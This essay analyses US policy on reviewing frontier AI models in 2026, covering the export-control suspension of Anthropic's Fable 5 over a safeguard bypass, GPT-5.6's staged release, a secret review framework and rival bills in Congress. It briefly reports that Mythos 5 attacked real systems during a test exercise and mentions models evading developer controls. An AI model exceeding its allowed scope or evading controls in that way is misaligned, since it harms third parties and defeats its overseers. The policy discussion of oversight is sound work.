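Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Weaker models also found them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, a foreign intelligence service could already get elsewhere whatever the bypass gave it, and the controls did little to keep those capabilities out of its hands.

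Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's best argument is that a harmless bypass may lead to a harmful one, and that officials could not know on 12 June whether this one would. That could justify a pause of a few days while they checked.

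It cannot justify a rule that any bypass is disqualifying. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's safeguards perfect. Simple arithmetic supports this. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding some narrow bypass in a given month, the chance that none would succeed would be about 1 in 23,000.

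A regulator therefore needs a measure of how serious a bypass is, and the industry has not agreed on one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. If a pass mark on such a scale had been set before June, the two sides could have argued about the technique's score instead of whether the government was worried.

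### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get the product.

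Such "is-informed" letters are common in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says they usually concern sales to particular buyers, and calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

The law firm Mayer Brown raises a more basic difficulty, which is that export law may not cover remote access to a model. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, while the model stays on those servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated this kind of access as outside export law. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power now. The firm does think, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a real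 basis for seeing a military intelligence risk.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, which left a court little time to rule. The withdrawal did not settle the legal question, so the department could send a similar letter to another company. A developer with a new model to sell may prefer to negotiate, since a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's lead over its rivals.

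Export law is also an odd tool for product safety, because it divides users by nationality and an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. It alarms allies too, because it cuts off their companies' access along with everyone else's. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility in US policy undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

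### GPT-5.6 and release in stages

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it released a limited preview instead, and Sam Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

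No statute stood behind the request, and OpenAI could have refused. But it had just watched a competitor lose its best models overnight.

Staged release is a form of provisional approval, and OpenAI could have reversed it at once because GPT-5.6 runs on OpenAI's servers. But it did not include the confirmatory study that a drug sponsor has to promise. Neither OpenAI nor the government announced what they hoped to learn from the 12 days or what result would have prevented the public release.

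Vetted partners are a poor sample for measuring misuse, since the government picks them because they are unlikely to attack anyone. But staged release gives them time to repair their systems before attackers get the same model, and a regulator could measure that progress. Suppose partners use a new model to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers can fix 50 a day. After 12 days 400 flaws would still be open, and after 20 days none would. A rule that ends the restricted stage once, say, 95 per cent of the serious flaws are fixed would give everybody a date to plan around. The rule would also need a time limit, or one slow software firm could delay wider release indefinitely.

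### The framework nobody published

The order gave agencies until 1 August to agree on a framework with the industry. A White House official announced on 3 August that the agencies had met the deadline. The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies but did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Outsiders know about the framework from people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs everyone who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which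 makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the aim is to catch dangers before release, open models need review most, because nobody can recall them afterward. Officials seem aware of the problem. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that they told companies in August they were considering adding open models.

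Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Protect Democracy, a legal non-profit, sued four federal offices to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers or whether a company under review may also share its model with a foreign government.

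Six companies accepted deadlines in December under their separate accord with the White House, but those deadlines do not specify what a model must score in the government's review.

### Why left and right both call it licensing

Both free-market and left-leaning analysts call the system "de facto licensing". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. In the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together they do. The government chooses the standard, decides who gets early access and indicates when a company may launch, and after 12 June every developer knows what may happen if it ignores a request.

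Thierer objects to the burden on companies, while Conner wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic's position is close to Conner's. On the day it lost Fable 5, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent, fair law based on technical facts.

Conner overstates the conflict in calling the June controls a contradiction of the order, because the order left export powers unchanged. OpenAI's case also differs from China's filing system, since an American developer can still launch a model without asking permission. But a licence matters because of what happens to a company that doesn't have one. By that test, the few firms whose models are capable enough to attract the government's attention effectively face licensing, and hardly any others do.

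The case for some government action is strong, and several critics accept it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, grants that review before release is reasonable, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Conner allows that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. Congress had provided no power for this purpose, so officials who thought the danger was immediate had to use an old law, rely on persuasion or do nothing. Anthropic later disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test exercise, which also makes close inspection of such models look sensible, although Lutnick's letter concerned a different problem.

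The government improvised for longer than these events required. An emergency order issued on a Friday evening can be defensible without published criteria, but it can still need them a few weeks later.

### What a security test has to hide

A developer preparing for review in late 2026 may learn the rules in a private briefing, if it gets one. Even people at the August meetings could not find a clear definition of the models the review covers. If the account given to Reuters is right, Anthropic took Fable 5 to the government, received approval and still lost the model three days after launch. Approval evidently did not mean that the government had accepted a known level of risk from bypasses.

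Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether officials were too strict with one company, too lenient with another or mistaken. De Mooy adds that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Fortune (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

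Some secrecy is easy to defend. It keeps developers from training on the NSA's hacking tasks, and it avoids showing foreign governments which kinds of attack American agencies worry about most. But these reasons apply to only part of a review:

| Part of the review | Risk in publishing it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and target software | Training to the test, useful hints for attackers | Keep secret |
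| Unfixed flaws in a model's safeguards | Others could exploit them | Keep secret until fixed |
| Kinds of ability tested | Small | Publish |
| Pass mark | Developers may aim just below it | Publish |
| Length and outcome of each review | May draw thieves to a strong model | Publish after release |

The pass mark is the hardest of these. A developer that knows the limit is a 20 per cent success rate at breaking into test networks will try to score just below it. But if the government keeps the tasks secret and runs them itself, the developer's main way to do that is to build a less dangerous model or better safeguards, which is the purpose of the limit. Another weakness of a secret limit is that officials can change it after seeing a score.

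There is also a precedent in export rules. De Mooy points out that the rules for encryption long used published key lengths, and those for computers used published performance figures, while the government kept its own assessment methods classified. A company could work out its duties from the public number. Hacking ability is harder to express in one number than key length, and any figure would need regular revision as models improve. That is a reason to date each version and announce changes in advance, but it does not explain why the current version has to be secret.

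De Mooy also proposes that every review end in one of a few stated outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction under a named law. Each decision would come with written reasons, and release would be the default if time ran out. The public was not told why GPT-5.6 was delayed or why the delay ended.

### Favour and retaliation

The dispute over Fable 5 followed months of hostility between Anthropic and the administration. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out.

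The evidence is mixed on whether the government acted against Anthropic out of concern about hacking or because of a grudge. Two weeks after the letter, the White House also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, and that suggests a real worry about hacking. But OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept a preview running, while Anthropic received a legal order, with a threat of criminal penalties, after its model had reached the public. Either the timing or a grudge could explain that difference. Even if the government acted in good faith, it cannot clear itself of the suspicion, because there was no published standard against which anyone could compare the two models.

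Favouritism would be harder to detect than punishment. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access to the restricted models, under unpublished criteria. Early access gives a security firm a considerable advantage over competitors that have to wait. Conner imagines an administration naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other's, or delaying a company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested go ahead. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but under the present arrangement the losing side might never find out if it had.

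Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest developers, also saw a draft of the framework in July and sent in edits, according to Fortune (2026), although the White House told Politico that it had consulted many more companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours these firms. Smaller developers that have not seen the framework cannot prepare for it, and Semafor reports concern in the industry that they will not volunteer for a process they know so little about. The government would then learn little about smaller developers, which it already knows less well than the large ones.

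## Bills in Congress and the developers' own proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three substantial proposals on frontier AI before it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers. Any of the three would give the government a statutory power to block dangerous models. In June, officials had to improvise that power from export law.

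### From testing to a veto

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an early bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would have had the Energy Department test advanced systems and use the results to develop options for standards and licensing. Congress could have chosen a pass mark after seeing the test results. A later bill would have given the government 45 days' access to new models, compared with 30 days in President Trump's voluntary order, but opponents blocked it in September 2026.

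In June 2026, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a broader draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Private verifiers would have tested the most powerful models and reported at least twice a year to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, CAISI would have worked with other officials and outside experts to decide how much risk was acceptable. LawAI opposed the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

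Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing it, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions and leaves courts to decide what was reasonable, usually after somebody has been hurt. The Senate draft would also have overridden state laws.

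Two days after that report, ARI (2026), the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The three current proposals all grant the last request. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, and compare the three:

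| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Position before release | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model |
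| Sponsors | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican | Democrat |

### SAFE AI: evaluators the company cannot send away

Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses it. METR's staff already have access at Anthropic similar to an employee's, but Anthropic can end that arrangement. If a law put evaluators inside a company, the company could not dismiss them.

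The sponsors published an outline in November, before the draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes a bill that would require developers to write safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. The government could also stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The draft makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors seem to have in mind cases like the attacks on outside systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.

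Testing models before internal use addresses risks that arise before a veto over public release could prevent them. But the law would have to define when internal use begins. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a researcher may try one for an hour or let it write code for weeks. If the law counts every trial, evaluators might have to test dozens of versions of a single model, but if it counts only company-wide use, a small team could run a dangerous version for months.

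The draft also lets CAISI require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on growth has some merit as an endpoint, because METR can estimate how fast time horizons are lengthening more reliably than it can estimate any one model's horizon. But METR's trend comes from many models over several years. Suppose CAISI allowed a company's best time horizon to double no faster than every six months. A model released six weeks after its predecessor could then have a horizon at most about 17 per cent longer. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended to 2.3 times the central estimate, so a test of that kind could not show whether the company had complied. The limit would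 be easier to check over a full year, when it would allow fourfold growth. Limits on inputs such as training compute are easier still to check, although a developer could make up for them with better algorithms.

Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. METR's latest estimate is that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to handle tasks 32 times as long as they do now by the time those measures took effect. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but it could spend part of the wait running the tests without a pass mark, so that it had some data when the duties began.

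### FRONTIER: following a plan, or having a good one

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be covered if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. This closes one way of staying under a compute threshold, but it doesn't address small models that perform well because they use more computing power to answer each question.

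According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. Its duties then increase with its revenue and spending. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a co-sponsor praises the link to research spending for sparing start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan had made a similar argument.

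The bill has three tiers of requirements, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports it. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. A large developer must also have a competent third party certify that it follows its chosen safety framework. Only a very large developer must have a licensed verifier judge whether its safety practices are good enough.

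The last two differ considerably. Suppose a large developer's framework requires its filter to stop 90 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, and the filter stops 92 per cent. The developer has followed its framework, so it gets its certificate. A verifier judging a very large developer with the same filter would have to decide whether letting 8 per cent through is acceptable.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, describes the bill's single standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The statute would not fix a testing method. Verifiers would compete, improve their methods and be held accountable for real-world outcomes. This might work for harms that happen often. But a verifier's record would be very weak evidence of how well it guards against catastrophes, while every developer would know which verifiers were easiest to satisfy. If a careless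 verifier passed 50 models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, it would have a 60 per cent chance of a spotless record. For a careful verifier whose 50 models each carried a 0.1 per cent chance, the figure would be 95 per cent.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the power extends to models that only the developer uses. The July text defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" without specifying how likely the catastrophe must be, so successive Secretaries might disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance this year qualifies.

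Under the June draft, CAISI would have set the acceptable level of risk, whereas under FRONTIER the verifiers judge adequacy. Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in the revised version. So Trahan has dropped the preemption that critics disliked without restoring the government's role in setting the standard. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

### One model under MONITOR

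Before introducing MONITOR, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions and that the law should require them everywhere. A release carried by Targeted News Service announced the bill on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a "full-on licensing regime", under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations and a developer could not release an advanced model without approval.

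An approval requirement needs a pass mark as well as a rule for who has to ask permission, and much depends on that mark. Suppose the regulator decides that a model, with its safeguards on, may succeed in no more than 5 per cent of attacks on a practice network. A developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 1 April. A verification organisation runs 60 attacks, and the model succeeds in two, or 3.3 per cent.

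Whether the model passes depends on how the regulator accounts for chance. If only the score counts, as in China's chatbot tests, the model passes. If the whole 95 per cent confidence interval must lie below the limit, as in the trial of the eye tool, the model fails, because the interval extends to about 11.5 per cent. If the verifier instead ran 900 attacks and 30 succeeded, the rate would be the same, but the interval would extend only to about 4.7 per cent and the model would pass.

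The verifier runs the extra attacks and sends its report on 20 March. By 1 April the regulator has not replied, so the model still lacks approval and stays off the market. A statute can instead treat silence as approval, as American drug law did until 1962. Without such a clause, the developer would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work. The Act requires an agency to deal with licence applications "within a reasonable time", and a court can order an agency to decide if it has delayed unreasonably. But the agency could normally still refuse approval, and the case might well last longer than the model's lead over its rivals.

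Under FRONTIER, the same developer could release the model on 1 April unless the government had intervened. An overworked regulator would therefore delay launches under MONITOR and miss dangers under FRONTIER. MONITOR is safer if the worst outcome is a catastrophe, but it causes more needless delay if most models are harmless, as they have been so far.

In May the developer retrains the model to write better code, and the regulator has to decide whether it is still the approved model. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan defined "material modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and any approval law would need a similar definition. As under the FDA's change plans for medical devices, the regulator could require a new application only when the updated model exceeded the 5 per cent limit or gained a different dangerous ability. If every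 update needed approval, Anthropic alone, at its 2026 pace, would have had to file a new application every five or six weeks, not counting minor versions.

### OpenAI's plan: a compulsory test without a veto

In June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation centred on a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, analysed the plan in detail and found that the evaluator could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could still release the model.

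The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Suppose CAISI has four teams that each need a month to evaluate a model, and the deadline is also a month. If six developers submit models at the same time, two of the models are released untested. The developers of the other four can release them regardless of the test results.

This is not approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because it lacks the veto that gives a firm a reason to produce good evidence. The results would still be useful, because customers could read them if CAISI published them, and a bad result could prompt the government to use another power, as it used export law in June.

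A second criticism concerns the endpoint. The institute objects that OpenAI's plan leaves the methods of measurement and the thresholds largely unspecified, and that suitable methods do not yet exist for much of what CAISI would have to measure. Terms such as "critical safety incident" also need definitions before anyone can enforce them. The institute cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, because four years later officials had still not settled what counts as reportable. OpenAI's plan commits the company to very little, since it makes the test compulsory but leaves its content for later, although a company can hardly be blamed for not inventing a reliable test of catastrophic risk in a policy paper.

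### Anthropic's plan: a number for harm

Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework, modeled on aviation testing, in the same month. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

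The draft is more specific than the other proposals about when the government may act. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

These numbers describe the harm, but an endpoint for testing would have to describe the model. Engineers can directly test whether emergency lights work for at least 10 minutes, as the FAA requires. A tester can't use a limit of 50 casualties to decide what score on a virology exam is too high, because nobody has established how such scores relate to casualties. The draft's test of "foreseeable" and "imminent" also sets no minimum probability. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people within a few years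 would cause 1,000 deaths on average, yet a court might not call the danger imminent. The list also omits chemical weapons, which Anthropic's own capability thresholds cover.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. They would have to report any imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so an evaluator who saw something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment would not yet have to report it. Periodic reviews could also miss models altogether when a company releases them often, as Anthropic did with five between June and November 2026.

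The companies could pay these evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator might still favor a company in the hope of being hired again. Drug companies also pay fees for the FDA's reviews, but they cannot choose another agency. Aviation has had a similar conflict of interest, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. Congress tightened the agency's control over those employees in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people.

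### What the companies stand to gain

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and that Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its safety concerns. He argues that the draft might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, when the government can try an old export law that contains no casualty figure.

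Anthropic has reason to want a high bar, since it lost Fable 5 for 19 days over a bypass that it said gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The government could hardly have shown an imminent danger to 50 people on that evidence. OpenAI had to hold back GPT-5.6 and would benefit from a deadline after which nobody could delay its releases. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, which would spare the company from meeting several sets of rules. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation "too blunt".

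These interests are a reason to read the drafts closely, but they do not make the drafts wrong. A high bar and a firm deadline would also protect a company from officials who wanted to punish it, and the June controls had raised the suspicion that some did. But under Anthropic's bar, a government that wanted to pause a release for a week to check a worrying result would have to show almost as much as one that wanted to ban the model. Congress could instead allow a short pause on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence for a longer one.

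Safety advocates reacted angrily to the leak of Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, and on 20 October the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Who writes the pass mark

None of the proposals contains a complete fixed endpoint, and they differ in who would supply the missing parts:

| Proposal | What the text provides | Who fills in the rest |
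|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal, 2025 | A testing programme | Congress, after the tests |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | "Acceptable levels" of risk mitigation | CAISI |
| FRONTIER | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers |
| SAFE AI | A duty to meet safety standards | The government |
| MONITOR | A duty to get approval | The regulator, using verifiers' tests |
| OpenAI's plan | A compulsory evaluation | Left open |
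| Anthropic's draft | Amounts of harm and three causes | Evaluators, then the Commerce Department |

The supporters of FRONTIER have a good case against putting test scores in a statute. If a statute set a limit on time horizons, Congress would have to amend it each time METR revised its tasks, because revisions change the scores of existing models.

But they use it to defend leaving too much undecided. The technical methods for measuring hacking ability may change every few months, but how much hacking ability the public should tolerate is a political choice. There is no reason for that choice to change as often, or for a verifier to make it. If one licensed verifier accepts a 5 per cent success rate on a hacking test and another accepts 10, a developer whose model scores 8 per cent will hire the second. Congress could set the acceptable risk itself or assign that choice to a named agency.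 The agency could then publish a dated version of each test and promise to apply it to every model submitted within, say, the next six months. Developers would know which test they had to pass, and it would never be more than six months out of date.

### What an agency may lawfully decide

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so a statute that delegates decisions to an agency has to guide how the agency makes them. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has required only an "intelligible principle", and it has accepted some very loose ones. "Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" would probably be enough. Delegating the decision to private verifiers is legally riskier. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps run, partly because the government agency keeps control of the decisions. MONITOR and FRONTIER would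 be easier to defend in court if the Commerce Department could overrule both a verifier's approvals and its refusals.

Clear wording in statutes has become more important. Until 2024 courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a word such as "frontier" means, although Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. A regulator that used a general power to "promote safety" to stop a company from automating its research would probably lose in court. The SAFE AI draft avoids much of that risk by expressly giving CAISI powers over limits on capability growth and levels of human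 oversight.

To make a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones, which often takes a year or more. It must also give reasons for the rule. A court can strike down a pass mark of 5 per cent if the agency cannot explain why it did not choose 10, and with catastrophic risks the explanation will rest partly on judgement. But in a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That would help an AI regulator with an uncertain forecast, as long as it was open about the uncertainty.

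Free speech law may limit how long the government can take to review a model. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, an approval requirement would resemble the film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Supreme Court ruled that officials could hold back a film only briefly and had to go to court promptly and prove their case. A bill with a short time limit and quick access to a judge would therefore be easier to defend than one that let an application wait indefinitely.

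The FDA avoids much of the delay of rulemaking because it seldom writes endpoints into binding rules. It publishes guidance on the outcomes it prefers for a disease, discusses the plan with the sponsor before the trial, and then decides on each product. An AI regulator could do the same and revise its guidance in weeks. But guidance does not bind developers, so a company could submit evidence from a different test, and the regulator would have to explain why that evidence was not good enough.
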